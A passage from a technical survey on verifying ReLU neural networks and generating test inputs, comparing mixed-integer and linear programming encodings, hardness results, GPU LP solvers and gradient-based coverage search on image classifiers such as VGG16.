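Interval arithmetic alone made little difference and slowed some checks down, one of them from 517 to 764 seconds. The small MILPs helped much more on hard cases, cutting one check from over an hour to 54 seconds, but they slowed down easy ones. A check that took 0.3 seconds with M = 10,000 took 19 seconds with the better bounds. The number of neurons is evidently a poor guide to difficulty. A network that controls an agent in a simple game has 300 hidden neurons and only 27 inputs, and its two checks took 2 and 7 seconds even with M = 10,000.

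Cheng and colleagues mainly wanted to find the smallest change that could alter the network's classification of any input, not just of one chosen image. This requires two copies of the network in the same program, one for the original input and one for the altered input, and no seed image confines the original to a small region. They solved it only for networks with 15 or 70 hidden neurons. The 15-neuron network took at most 1.5 seconds, while the slowest 70-neuron case took 37 minutes with CPLEX running 360-way in parallel. Even then, they sometimes had to restrict the program to inputs that the network classified with high confidence. In one case, the predicted class had to be at least 78 times as probable as any other.

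### Adversarial digits from CPLEX

Fischetti and Jo (2017), in *Deep Neural Networks as 0-1 Mixed Integer Linear Programs*, used CPLEX 12.7 to build adversarial digits on a four-core notebook. They required the network to misclassify each digit as the one five places on, so a 0 had to be read as a 5 and a 6 as a 1. The output for the wrong digit had to exceed every other output by at least 20%. The solver minimised the total change over all pixels, with no limit on any single pixel. This measure favours large changes to few pixels, and two or three well-chosen ones were often enough.

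A tester can impose a new requirement on the test input by adding a constraint to the mixed-integer program. When Fischetti and Jo limited each pixel's change to 0.2, the solver had to spread the change over more pixels. They also required the wrong label's activation to exceed every other label's by at least 20%, and a gradient attack would need a redesigned objective to guarantee that margin.

The experiment used 100 problems on each of five networks. Each problem had a limit of 300 seconds, and runs that hit it count as 300 seconds in the averages. "Tightened" means that the bounds were computed beforehand by solving small MILPs, with up to five minutes for each bound. The times do not include this preparation, which a tester needs to do only once per network.

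| Hidden layers | Hidden neurons | Solved, basic | Solved, tightened | Average time, basic | Average time, tightened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 8, 8 | 24 | 100% | 100% | 1.0 s | 0.6 s |
| 8, 8, 8, 8, 8, 8 | 48 | 97% | 100% | 48 s | 7.5 s |
| 20, 10, 8, 8 | 46 | 64% | 100% | 159 s | 12 s |
| 20, 10, 8, 8, 8 | 54 | 24% | 98% | 263 s | 44 s |
| 20, 20, 10, 10, 10 | 70 | 7% | 67% | 291 s | 171 s |

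Tightening the bounds raised the share of problems solved on the largest network almost tenfold, but the average time with tightened bounds still roughly quadrupled between 54 and 70 neurons. The increase would have been larger without the time limit, which lowered the 70-neuron average. Fischetti and Jo report times of an hour or more for networks with 104 and 186 hidden neurons. DeepCover's LPs were much faster on larger networks, but each searched only one activation pattern.

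"Solved" here means that CPLEX proved its solution optimal. An unfinished run can still return a usable adversarial digit. On the 70-neuron network with tightened bounds, the gap between the best solution found and the proven lower bound averaged 11.4% over all 100 runs, including those with no gap.

Fischetti and Jo also looked for the input that activates each hidden neuron most strongly, which is close to what neuron coverage requires. On the 24-neuron network, each of these problems took less than a second to solve. Their preliminary gradient search often found no input that activated the neuron. An exact maximum of zero proves that a neuron can never have a positive output. A tester could therefore remove permanently inactive neurons from the coverage requirements, and so find out whether DeepCT's last uncovered pairs were reachable.

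The tester can get a valid solution to the network's equations by running the network on any input within the permitted pixel range and reading off the other variables. Finding a first solution is therefore easy, though it is the hard part of many MILPs. Fischetti and Jo suggest using gradient search to find a good starting solution and the MILP solver to improve it. For an adversarial example, the starting input must also be misclassified, but a gradient attack can usually find one.

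### Total neurons and open neurons

Fischetti and Jo computed bounds that hold for every possible image, so that they could reuse them. Tjeng and colleagues handled much larger networks by computing new bounds for each test image, considering only images within the permitted distance of it. In a small region, many neurons cannot change state, so they need no 0/1 variable. Neurons whose bounds allow both signs do need one, and are called open neurons.

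For every image in the full test sets, Tjeng and colleagues checked whether the region around it contained a misclassified image. They used Gurobi 7.5.2 on eight processor cores, with a limit of 1,200 seconds per image. For the MNIST networks below, each pixel could change by up to 0.1. For CIFAR-10 colour photographs, each pixel could change by up to 2/255 for the small network and 8/255 for the large one. The last column gives the share of images for which Gurobi found an adversarial example or proved that none existed.

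| Network | Training method | Total hidden neurons | Open neurons (average) | Average time | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | gradient attack | 400 | 55 | 3.7 s | 100% |
| MNIST, fully connected | semidefinite bound | 500 | 298 | 312 s | 83.6% |
| MNIST, small convolutional | LP bound | 4,804 | 121 | 3.5 s | 100% |
| MNIST, small convolutional | gradient attack | 4,804 | 546 | 136 s | 97.0% |
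| MNIST, large convolutional | LP bound | 48,064 | 312 | 46 s | 99.99% |
| CIFAR-10, small convolutional | LP bound | 6,244 | 371 | 22 s | 99.6% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | LP bound | 107,496 | 1,906 | 15 s | 99.7% |

The 500-neuron network was the hardest, taking nearly seven times as long as the one with 48,064 neurons. The two small convolutional networks for MNIST give the best comparison because they have the same architecture. Differences in training left one with 121 open neurons and an average time of 3.5 seconds, and the other with 546 open neurons and an average time of 136 seconds.

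All these networks were trained to be robust, but by different methods. Training with a gradient attack uses adversarial examples that the attack finds. Training with an LP bound instead reduces an upper limit on the worst possible error, calculated from a relaxation of the network. It therefore favors weights for which the relaxation is accurate, and such weights also leave fewer neurons whose active or inactive state the solver must determine. This makes the problem easier to solve with a solver based on the same kind of relaxation.

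The 500-neuron network and the large convolutional network for MNIST have similar numbers of open neurons but very different solve times. Tjeng and colleagues also counted how many wrong digits the bounds ruled out before the search began. The average was 6.9 of the nine for the large convolutional network and zero for the 500-neuron network, so Gurobi had many more wrong digits left to consider in the smaller network.

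The ResNet result supports the paper's claim to have verified a network with over 100,000 ReLUs, but that network misclassifies 72.9% of the test images even without any changes. Those images are already settled, since an image that the network gets wrong is its own counterexample. Gurobi left 0.31% of the test images unsettled, which is about 1.1% of those the network classifies correctly. That is still a good result, although the network is too inaccurate for most practical uses.

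On the small MNIST network trained with an LP bound, Gurobi settled more than 95% of the images without branching. The hardest image took 1,387 branch-and-bound nodes, each with its own LP, while one image took 50,360 nodes on the version trained with a gradient attack. A few images can therefore take up most of the solving time, which an average would not show.

Tjeng and colleagues removed their improvements one at a time on the same LP-trained network. The full method took 3.5 seconds per image. The time rose to 7.8 seconds without the interval arithmetic that precedes the LPs, and to 58 seconds with bounds computed for all possible images, plus an hour of preparation for the whole network. Using one constant M for both bounds raised the time to 4,598 seconds, nearly all spent computing the bounds. The choice of solver mattered less. The free solvers Cbc and GLPK averaged 19 and 36 seconds,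 although GLPK ran out of time on nearly 4% of the images.

Sparser weights also help. For the 500-neuron network, Tjeng and colleagues set the smallest 80% of the first layer's weights and 25% of the second layer's to zero. The solver then ran out of time on 3.2% of images, down from 16.5%, while the error on unaltered images rose only from 4.18% to 4.22%. Influencing how a network is trained may therefore help a tester more than a faster computer would.

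### Adversarial examples that gradient search misses

The exact search also lets us measure how much a good approximate method misses. Tjeng and colleagues compared the exact search with projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes repeated gradient steps and returns to the permitted region whenever a step leaves it.

On the small LP-trained network with a limit of 0.1, the exact search showed that 4.38% of the test images had a misclassified image within range, including those the network already got wrong. PGD found 4.11%. On a network trained for a limit of 0.4, the exact figure was 48.98% and PGD found 39.22%. This network misclassified 26.13% of the test images before any change, and PGD found only 57% of the other vulnerable images. It was most likely to fail when the closest adversarial example lay near the edge of the permitted region. More random starting points would probably have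 narrowed the gap, but measuring it required the exact search.

These are yes-or-no results within a fixed distance. Finding the closest adversarial example is harder because the tester doesn't know in advance how small the search region can be. Tjeng and colleagues solved that problem for ordinarily trained digit classifiers with only 40 and 60 hidden neurons. A tester can also repeat the yes-or-no search at different distances, halving the range of possible answers each time.

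### What NP-completeness implies

The underlying problem is to decide whether any input to a ReLU network satisfies a given set of linear constraints on the network's inputs and outputs. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) state in *Reluplex* that this problem is NP-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems in NP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. A proposed input is easy to check by running the network on it.

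To show that the question is as hard as any in NP, Katz and colleagues translate a standard logic problem, 3-SAT, into a network. A 3-SAT formula has yes-or-no variables and a list of clauses, each of which is true if at least one of its three entries is true. With 1 for true and 0 for false, one ReLU computes a clause with entries p, q and r:

y = 1 − max(0, 1 − (p + q + r))

If all three entries in a clause are 0, the clause's output y is 0, and if at least one is 1, y is 1. For an entry like "not p", the network uses 1 − p. The last neuron adds up the clause outputs, and for a formula with 50 clauses, the output constraint requires a total of 50. An input that meets this constraint is a solution to the formula, so a method that found such inputs quickly for every network would also solve every 3-SAT formula quickly.

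A network's inputs can take any value between 0 and 1, so the translation must also force them towards 0 or 1. To do this, Katz and colleagues add the ReLU expression max(0, ε − x) + max(0, x − 1 + ε) and require it to lie between 0 and ε. This doesn't exclude intermediate values, because the expression is 0 at x = 0.5, which meets the requirement. Requiring max(0, ½ − x) + max(0, x − ½) to equal ½ does work, because the two sides are equal only when x is 0 or 1.

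In *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks*, Sälzer and Lange (2022) repaired flaws in both halves of the original proof, so its result stands. They also showed that the problem is already NP-hard for networks with one hidden layer and one output, so the difficulty does not come from depth.

The result implies that no exact method can be fast on every network unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. Replacing CPLEX or the big-M encoding would not change this. The result does not imply that a particular trained network is hard to analyze, or that the time must double with each neuron. Adversarial examples may also still be easy to find, since a network may have plenty of them.

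Experiments by Katz and colleagues show that a solver can need far fewer splits than in the worst case. Their solver, Reluplex, extends the simplex method by letting a neuron's output be temporarily inconsistent with its input sum. It repairs the inconsistency later and splits into the active and inactive cases only after repeated repairs fail. They applied it to 45 networks for a prototype aircraft collision-avoidance system called ACAS Xu, each with five inputs and 300 hidden neurons. Splitting on about 10% of the neurons was often enough to determine the cases for the rest. Still, of the ten properties they tested, Reluplex timed out without a result on one and timed out on four networks for another.

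They also compared Reluplex with Gurobi on eight simple queries, with a limit of four hours. Gurobi solved three in about a second each and failed on the other five, while Reluplex solved all eight in 93 seconds or less. This is weak evidence about mixed-integer programming in general, because the Gurobi encoding used "a very large positive constant" for M, which made its relaxation very weak. Tjeng and colleagues used tight bounds, and their mixed-integer method found the closest adversarial digits two to three orders of magnitude faster than Reluplex.

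*Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) shows that exact verification can stay hard even when small random errors upset any fine balance among a network's weights, under a standard assumption slightly stronger than P ≠ NP. After random noise with a standard deviation of about 0.0005 is added to every weight and bias, no exact method can have a polynomial expected running time for every starting network. Soltanalian states that the theorem does not imply that typical trained networks are hard to verify.

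Another approach is to list all of a network's linear pieces, which is feasible when the input is very small. For a fixed number of inputs, the number of pieces grows only polynomially with the number of neurons, but the exponent rises with the number of inputs. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) shows that this brute-force listing is "basically best possible" in how its running time depends on the number of inputs. That is discouraging for an image with 784 pixels, and the paper concludes that practical methods need heuristics or networks with a special structure.

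### Formulations in 2025 and 2026

Big-M is still the usual starting point. *Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models* (2026) notes that it remains popular because it is simple, although researchers have proposed several alternatives. *DCEmbed* (2026), which also embeds networks in optimisation problems, uses big-M with and without solver-based bound tightening as baselines, both of which Fischetti and Jo would have known in 2017.

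One line of work adds constraints that link several neurons. Kim and Luedtke (2025), in *On Integer Programming for the Binarized Neural Network Verification Problem*, apply this to binarized networks, whose weights are −1, 0 or 1 and whose hidden neurons output only +1 or −1. These networks suit small devices because they need little memory and power. Each hidden neuron is a yes-or-no variable, so the problem is close to pure integer programming. But linking one layer to the next still requires big-M constraints, and the relaxation is weak.

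Kim and Luedtke go through the network one layer at a time, keeping a list of restrictions on each layer's outputs. First they look for neurons that can have only one output in the region. If fixing those neurons does not solve the problem at the first node of the search, they look for pairs of neurons with an impossible combination of outputs. Each check involves only one layer and no big-M constraints, so it is far easier than the full problem.

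The same idea would help with the ReLU example above. Since F2 and F3 can't both be active near (0.1, 0), a tester could add the constraint that their 0/1 variables sum to at most 1. This would lower the LP's upper bound on G3 from 1.25 to 0.875, close to the true maximum of 0.8, without any branching.

Kim and Luedtke also included the choice of the wrong digit in the program, whereas earlier integer programs for these networks handled each digit separately. They tested nine MNIST networks of 200 to 1,100 hidden neurons, with ten images each, and could verify larger changes to the image within the time limit than existing integer-programming methods. Their method is strongest at proving that no adversarial example exists. They contrast it with a 2019 heuristic by Khalil and colleagues, which works backwards from the output layer and is good at finding adversarial examples but can't prove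 their absence.

Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Mixed-Integer Optimization with Neural Constraints via Dual Decomposition*, take the network out of the integer program altogether. They deal with planning problems in which a network predicts the cost or effect of a decision. Their method keeps two copies of the decision, one for the integer program and one for the network, and repeats the following steps:

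1. A MILP solver updates the first copy, with a penalty for differing from the second.
2. A gradient method updates the second copy, with a penalty for differing from the first.
3. The algorithm adjusts the penalties according to the remaining difference, and stops when the copies agree.

The number of integer variables no longer depends on network size. In one test, a big-M encoding enlarged a problem from 500 variables to 5.9 million, and the solver SCIP did not finish within two hours. On another large case, the decomposition took 8.7 seconds, while the big-M version took at least 900.

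The faster approach is not guaranteed to find the best solution overall. Zeng and colleagues write that it loses no optimality, but their theorem guarantees only a point that satisfies the standard first-order conditions for an optimum, which a suboptimal point can also satisfy. The theorem also assumes that the network's contribution to the objective is convex (bowl-shaped) and that its slope changes gradually. ReLU networks are rarely convex, and their slope jumps wherever a neuron changes state.

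The method is also less useful for generating test inputs than for planning. Many of the integer variables in a planning problem describe the plan, but in the search for the closest misclassified image, the 0/1 variables describe the neurons. Moving the network out of the integer program therefore removes almost all of the solver's work and leaves what is essentially a gradient attack.

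## How large a network linear programs can handle

A tester can turn the mixed-integer program back into a linear one by fixing each neuron in the state it has at the seed, as DeepCover does. This leads to real test inputs but misses those in other regions. Alternatively, the tester can relax every 0/1 variable, so that it can take any value in between, and never branch. The relaxation covers every region but may return a solution that the network never produces. Both methods avoid the exponential search, but the linear program still grows with the network.

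### Staying in the seed's region

Two years before DeepCover, Bastani, Vytiniotis and colleagues (2016), in *Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints*, used LPs to look for adversarial examples. They fixed every ReLU in its state at the seed and required the largest value in each max-pooling patch to remain the largest. The LP minimises the L-infinity distance from the seed and requires a wrong class to score highest. For speed, they tried only one wrong class per image, the one with the second-highest score at the seed. These LPs encode the whole network, whereas DeepCover's encode it only as far as the chosen pair of neurons.

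Such an LP has at least one inequality per hidden neuron, and most of them have no effect on the answer. In a small illustration with eight hidden neurons, two inequalities define the whole region and the other six hold automatically. Bastani and colleagues therefore add inequalities lazily:

1. They solve the LP with its equations but without its inequalities.
2. They check the solution against all the inequalities.
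3. They add the ones it violates and solve again, until a solution violates none.

The final answer is the same as for the full LP. Leaving out constraints cannot increase the minimum distance, so if the smaller LP's solution meets every constraint, no other point that meets them all is closer. In the worst case, the solver ends up including every constraint.

This saves work in DeepCover's LP for F1 and G1, with the seed (0.1, 0). Without the neuron inequalities, the closest input is the seed itself. The seed violates the conditions for F1 and G1, which must both switch off, so the tester adds those two conditions. The next solution lies just beyond (0.02, −0.08), where F2 and F3 already have the required states, so the search ends without using half of the neuron conditions.

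On LeNet, a small convolutional network for MNIST with 99.08% accuracy, lazy constraints cut the time per image from over two minutes to about 1.5 seconds. Bastani and colleagues compared the LP with L-BFGS, a standard gradient-based optimiser, which took about as long. The table shows the share of test images for which each method found an adversarial example within 20 of the 255 brightness levels.

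| Network | Found by L-BFGS | Found by LP |
|---|---|---|
| Original LeNet | 1.32% | 7.15% |
| Retrained on L-BFGS examples | 0.99% | 6.97% |
| Retrained on LP examples | 1.12% | 5.03% |

On the original network, the LP found over five times as many adversarial examples as L-BFGS. A one-step gradient attack found only one among the 10,000 test images. The experiment does not include a repeated gradient attack such as PGD, which would have been a harder baseline. Retraining on L-BFGS examples reduced the number that L-BFGS found by a quarter but barely changed the number that the LP found. A tester who measures robustness with the same method that produced the training examples will therefore overestimate the improvement.

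Bastani and colleagues also ran the LP on NiN, a 23-layer network for CIFAR-10. The LP took 10 to 15 seconds per image on an eight-core processor and found adversarial examples for 61.5% of the images, at an average distance of only 2.82 brightness levels. Retraining lowered the share to 59.6%.

All these shares are lower limits, because a closer adversarial example may lie in another region or belong to a class that the search did not try. The region also tends to shrink as networks grow, since every neuron adds a boundary that the new input must not cross. In a very large network, the region could be narrower than one brightness level and so contain no other image that a standard file can store, though NiN was evidently not large enough for this to happen.

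### Relaxing every neuron

Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, tested how much relaxed LPs alone can prove. They replaced each ReLU with its tightest linear relaxation and solved every resulting LP to optimality. For each image, they went through the network layer by layer, solving two LPs per hidden neuron to compute its bounds. They then solved one LP for each wrong class to minimise the correct class's lead over it. If every minimum is positive, the region being tested contains no adversarial example.

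Salman and colleagues tested modestly sized networks, including fully connected ones with up to nine hidden layers of 500 neurons and convolutional ones such as the 4,804-neuron architecture that Tjeng and colleagues used. Solving around 100 million LPs with the free solver ECOS still took more than 22 CPU-years, or about seven seconds per LP, spread over a cluster of 1,000 machines. The LPs took longer in deeper layers, as they did in DeepCover.

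The table compares three methods on MNIST. PGD can find adversarial examples but can't prove that none exist, so its column is a lower limit on the share of vulnerable images. The last two columns give the share of images for which each method failed to prove that no adversarial example exists. All figures include images that the network misclassifies without any change. The MILP solver had a time limit of one hour per problem.

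| Hidden layers | Training method | Pixel limit | PGD found one | No proof from MILP | No proof from relaxed LPs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100, 100 | ordinary | 0.03 | 20.37% | 48.67% | 65.70% |
| 100, 100 | gradient attack | 0.1 | 15.86% | 34.37% | 61.59% |
| 500 | semidefinite bound | 0.1 | 11.51% | 30.81% | 60.14% |
| 100, 100 | LP bound | 0.1 | 13.39% | 14.45% | 17.24% |

(The 500-neuron network is the one that Tjeng and colleagues found hardest. Salman and colleagues list it as trained with a gradient attack, apparently by mistake.)

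In the second row, the MILP solver proved at least 27% of the test images safe where the relaxed LPs could not. For each of those images, some relaxed LP has a solution in which a wrong class scores at least as high as the correct one, although no real image in the region produces such scores. The difference is below three percentage points only for the network trained with a similar relaxation.

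Salman and colleagues also estimated the distance to the closest adversarial example for ten images from each dataset. On MNIST networks with ordinary or gradient-attack training, the distance to the closest adversarial example PGD found was 1.5 to 5 times the distance the LPs could prove safe. On CIFAR-10 the ratio was between 1.5 and 2. The true distance lies between the two estimates, but its exact value is unknown for most of these networks.

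A better solver would not have closed the gap, because these LPs were already solved to optimality. Salman and colleagues proved that the same limit applies to a family of methods that relax each neuron separately, including quick ones that need no LP solver. In the second row of the table, one of those quick methods left 71.34% of images without a proof, so the extra computing gained about ten percentage points. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) later passed the limit with a tighter relaxation of single neurons. It also points out that finding the tightest relaxation of an entire network is as hard as the original problem.

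### Solutions that no input produces

The small network shows why a relaxed solution may not work as a test input. Suppose a tester wants the sum for G3 to be at least 1 at some input within 0.1 of (0.1, 0). Maximising that sum in the relaxed LP gives the input (0, −0.1) and these values.

| Quantity | In the relaxed solution | In the real network |
|---|---|---|
| Output of F1 | 0 | 0 |
| Output of F2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
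| Output of F3 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Sum for G3 | 1.25 | 0.8 |

F3's sum is −0.1 at this input, so its real output is zero, but the relaxation allows an output of up to 0.05. G3 multiplies that by 9, adding 0.45 to its sum. The true maximum is 0.8, so no input in the region meets the tester's requirement.

The tester can still run the returned input through the network, and in this example it happens to be the best one available. This isn't guaranteed in general, and in a deep network each layer adds errors to those of the layer before. A relaxed LP is reliable when it has no solution, because that proves no input meets the tester's requirement. This would have happened here if the tester had asked for a sum of at least 1.3.

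### The size of one program for VGG16

VGG16 is an image classifier from 2014 with about 138 million weights. It takes a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, or 150,528 input values, and has 13 convolutional and three fully connected layers. A linear program for the whole network needs one equation per neuron, with one coefficient per incoming weight.

| Part of VGG16 | Neurons | Incoming weights per neuron | Coefficients |
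|---|---|---|---|
| 2 layers at 224 × 224 | 6.42 million | 27 or 576 | 1.94 billion |
| 2 layers at 112 × 112 | 3.21 million | 576 or 1,152 | 2.77 billion |
| 3 layers at 56 × 56 | 2.41 million | 1,152 or 2,304 | 4.62 billion |
| 3 layers at 28 × 28 | 1.20 million | 2,304 or 4,608 | 4.62 billion |
| 3 layers at 14 × 14 | 0.30 million | 4,608 | 1.39 billion |
| Fully connected layers | 9,192 | 4,096 or 25,088 | 0.12 billion |

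This comes to 13.6 million ReLUs and 15.5 billion coefficients, or about 15 billion after accounting for neurons at the edges of the image, which have fewer inputs. A solver typically stores each coefficient as an 8-byte number with a 4-byte position, so the equations alone take about 180 GB. The network's weights take 0.55 GB at 4 bytes each. The difference comes from the convolutional layers, where all the neurons in a feature map share their weights. VGG16's second layer has only 36,864 weights, but the LP repeats them for every position in the image, which makes 1.85 billion coefficients.

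DeepCover's largest LP for a fully connected MNIST network had 3,894 constraints and about 82,500 weights, which fit in 1 MB. At the same rate of two constraints per neuron and four per input value, an LP for VGG16 needs about 28 million constraints. Keeping the same element as the maximum in each max-pooling patch adds another 4.6 million.

Some requirements involve only part of the network. An LP for just the first layer of VGG16 has 87 million coefficients and takes about 1 GB. But a tester has to solve a separate LP for each coverage target, and VGG16 has millions of targets. The method of Salman and colleagues would require 27 million LPs per image. Even at their average of seven seconds per LP, that would take about six years of computing, and most of the LPs would be far larger than the ones they solved.

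### What the solver does with the coefficients

Besides storing the matrix, an interior-point solver has to solve a large system of linear equations at each step towards the optimum. It does this by factorisation, which rewrites a matrix as a product of simpler ones. Factorisation is fast when each constraint involves only a few variables, but in VGG16 the average equation has over 1,000 coefficients, and neighbouring neurons share many of their inputs. Eliminating one variable then links others that had no direct connection, so the factors fill up with new nonzero entries.

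A fully filled-in block for one 14-by-14 layer, with 100,352 neurons, would take 40 GB even if the solver stored only half of the symmetric matrix. Factorising it would take about 1.7 × 10¹⁴ multiplications at every step. Doubling the number of rows in such a block multiplies the work by eight. A good ordering of the equations can avoid some of the fill-in, so the actual memory and computation needed for VGG16 are hard to predict.

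Parker, Dowson and colleagues (2025), in *Nonlinear Optimization with GPU-Accelerated Neural Network Constraints*, measured the effect on adversarial examples for MNIST. Their networks use smooth functions instead of the ReLU, so the problems are not LPs, but as with LPs, the interior-point solver has to factorise a matrix that contains the network's weights. In one formulation, the solver receives a variable and an equation for each neuron. In the other, it handles only the network's inputs and outputs, and separate software calculates the outputs and their derivatives.

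| Weights and biases | Solver receives every neuron | Solver sees inputs and outputs only |
|---|---|---|
| 167,000 | 19 s | 3 s |
| 1 million | 348 s | 4 s |
| 5 million | 11,536 s | 10 s |
| 18 million | over 5 hours | 63 s |

At 5 million parameters, the first version spent over 99% of its time inside the solver. On a similar problem from power-grid planning, it spent 96% of its time on factorisation alone. The other version handled 274 million parameters in 45 seconds, or 3 seconds when a graphics processor (GPU) evaluated the network. But it finds only a local optimum, the best solution in its neighbourhood, and can't prove that no better one exists. Parker and colleagues note that a solver with no access to the neurons cannot build the relaxations needed for a proof.

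Extra processors help less with a single huge LP than with many independent ones. Salman and colleagues could easily share out their 100 million LPs because those within a layer do not depend on one another. Within a single LP, each simplex step starts from the corner that the previous step reached, and an interior-point solver must finish one factorisation before it begins the next. *Enforcing convex constraints in Graph Neural Networks* (2025) adds that classical solvers rely on sparse linear algebra, which is hard to speed up on GPUs.

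### Rounding in a large program

Errors within the solver's tolerance, one millionth by default in CPLEX, can add up in a large network and carry through to later layers. A neuron in VGG16's first fully connected layer has 25,088 inputs. If each input were off by one millionth and every weight had a magnitude of 0.01, the neuron's sum would be off by 0.00025 if all the errors shifted it in the same direction, and by less than 0.000002 if they mostly cancelled.

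A deviation of 0.0001 matters when millions of neurons have sums near zero. If VGG16's sums were spread evenly between −1 and 1, about 1,400 of them would be within 0.0001 of zero, and each of those neurons could have a different state in the real network than in the LP. Raising the safety margin ε prevents this but rules out more inputs, and the seed itself may not satisfy the margin for neurons that must keep their states.

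Images involve another kind of rounding, because most files store brightness in whole levels. Bastani and colleagues found that rounding an LP solution to whole levels often restored the correct class, so when they generated examples for retraining, they required the wrong class to lead by at least 3.0 in the network's raw scores. A tester can easily catch rounding errors in a test input by running the rounded image through the network. The errors are more serious when the tester wants to prove that no misclassified input exists, because there is no image to check.

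### Linear programming on graphics processors

Since about 2021, researchers have developed LP solvers that avoid factorisation. The best known is PDLP, which *An Overview of GPU-based First-Order Methods for Linear Programming and Extensions* (2025) describes as a potential rival to simplex and interior-point solvers. PDLP keeps a trial solution and a weight for each constraint. At each step, it moves the solution in the direction that lowers the sum of the objective and the weighted constraint violations, then raises the weights on constraints that are still violated. This takes little more than multiplying the constraint matrix by a vector, which GPUs do well. However, methods of this kind have traditionally had difficulty reaching very precise solutions.

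These solvers are improving fast. In *cuPDLPx*, Lu, Peng and Yang (2025) report speed-ups of roughly 7 to 11 times over an earlier GPU version on two standard collections of LPs. In *H-PDLP*, Lu and Tang (2026) present a solver designed to return either an optimal solution or a certificate that none exists. A tester needs both, because an infeasible relaxed LP proves that no input meets the test's requirements. NVIDIA advertises its cuOpt solver as over 5,000 times faster than CPU solvers, which is presumably a best case. About a dozen of the 61 problems in NVIDIA's test set for cuOpt's interior-point method have more than a million variables and constraints, whereas VGG16's LP would have nearly 14 million variables.

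Approximate solutions can still give rigorous bounds. The LP from the beginning minimises x + y subject to x + 2y ≥ 4 and 3x + y ≥ 6, and the optimal multipliers for these constraints are 0.4 and 0.2. Suppose a GPU solver stops early at 0.39 and 0.19. Multiplying the constraints by these numbers and adding them gives 0.96x + 0.97y ≥ 2.7. Since x and y are not negative, x + y is also at least 2.7. This bound is valid, though slightly weaker than the true minimum of 2.8, and checking it takes only a few multiplications. *GEAR* (2026), a solver for general nonlinear problems, uses this principle on batches of LPs on a GPU. It still sends the 16 cases with the weakest bounds to a CPU for a more exact solution.

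Work on neural networks seems to have made little use of solvers such as PDLP and cuOpt. *Fit-LRP* (2026), a verifier built around exact LPs, has no GPU support because linear programming is "CPU-centric". There seems to be no published run of PDLP or cuOpt on an LP for a whole network as large as VGG16, although PDLP is designed for large LPs.

Memory need not rule out a network as large as VGG16. PDLP only multiplies by the constraint matrix, and multiplying by a convolutional layer's part of the matrix is the same calculation as running that layer. A solver written for neural networks could therefore work from VGG16's 0.55 GB of weights without storing the matrix's 15 billion coefficients. *Scaling the Convex Barrier with Active Sets* describes how researchers have already built specialised solvers for relaxed networks because general-purpose ones did not scale well with network size.

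## Gradient search and fuzzing on larger networks

A linear program for VGG16 needs about 15 billion coefficients, but running the network on an image takes a fraction of a second. Testers of large networks therefore mostly use methods that only run the network and sometimes compute gradients. If one of these searches fails, the wanted input may still exist.

### What a gradient gives the tester

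A backward pass calculates the gradient, which has one number for each input value. It works from the chosen neuron back to the input, layer by layer, using the same weights as the forward run. The gradient through an inactive ReLU is zero. The backward pass takes about as many multiplications as the forward run, regardless of the number of pixels, so the two together take about as much computation as running the network two or three times. For VGG16, Pei and colleagues measured around 120 milliseconds per image for the prediction and the gradient together, on a single graphics card.

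Suppose a tester wants to activate G3 in the small network, starting from (0.1, 0.02) and changing each input by at most 0.1. Only F1 is active in the first layer. G3 gives F1 a weight of −1, and F1 gives a and b weights of 4 and 1, so the gradient of G3's sum is (−4, −1), and lowering both inputs raises the sum. The fast gradient sign method uses only the signs of the gradient and changes each input by the full 0.1 in one step, reaching (0, −0.08). There, F1 is inactive, F2 is active, and G3's sum has risen from −0.42 to 0.64. DeepCover's LP would have found no input that activates G3 from this seed, because it keeps the first-layer states fixed.

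Now suppose the tester needs a sum of at least 0.9. At (0, −0.08) the gradient is (0, −8), so lowering b would increase the sum, but b is already at its limit and the search is stuck at 0.64. The input (0, 0.12) is also within the permitted distance and has a sum of 0.96. Every path to it from (0, −0.08) passes through inputs where the sum is zero or lower, so a search that only ever increases the sum never reaches it. Restarting from random points would probably work here.

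### From single neurons to groups in VGG16

Sun and colleagues used gradients to look for sign-sign pairs in networks too large for their LPs. For a given pair and seed, the search works as follows.

1. It changes the seed with the fast gradient sign method to get a first candidate for the second input.
2. It runs the network on both inputs and stops if they meet the whole condition.
3. If a neuron that should have kept its state has changed, the candidate is too far from the seed, and the search moves it closer.
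4. If all those neurons kept their states but the pair has not flipped, the search moves the candidate further away.
5. It adjusts the step by binary search, halving it as it closes in, and moves on to another seed after a fixed number of steps.

The pseudocode uses the gradient of the whole network, not of the two neurons in the pair. The direction therefore has little to do with the pair being tested, and the search mostly adjusts how far to move along it. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the search works only if a suitable partner for the seed lies along the gradient direction. An LP can look for that partner anywhere in the seed's region, but not outside it.

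On a convolutional network for CIFAR-10, the search reached more than 90% sign-sign coverage. VGG16 is much harder because its largest layers have 3.2 million neurons each, and many of them flip at nearly the same moment as an image changes. This makes it very hard to find a step that flips exactly one. Sun and colleagues therefore replaced single neurons with groups, which they call features, and limited each condition group to a share of its layer. They tested 2,000 randomly sampled pairs of groups.

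| Size limit | Neurons in a group, largest layers | Neurons in a group, layer of 4,096 | Adversarial share of tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | up to 3,211 | up to 4 | 10.5% |
| 0.5% | up to 16,056 | up to 20 | 13.6% |
| 1% | up to 32,112 | up to 40 | 14.6% |

Whether groups make the criterion easier depends on how the tester chooses them. By the paper's definition, a group changes only if every neuron in it flips and all the others in the layer keep their states. This would be harder than flipping one neuron if the group is fixed in advance, but easier if the group can be whichever neurons happened to flip, up to the size limit. Sun and colleagues presumably mean the second when they call the groups arbitrary. If so, sign-sign coverage is a much looser requirement on VGG16 than on the small digit classifiers, and the two sets of results are not comparable.

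The adversarial examples typically changed about half of the pixels, each by very little, and smaller groups gave smaller changes. In another run, with groups of up to 10% of a layer, the tests also had to push neurons above the highest values seen in training. The share of adversarial examples rose to 22.7%, but their average distance was 3.49 (presumably out of 255 brightness levels), far greater than in the sign-sign runs.

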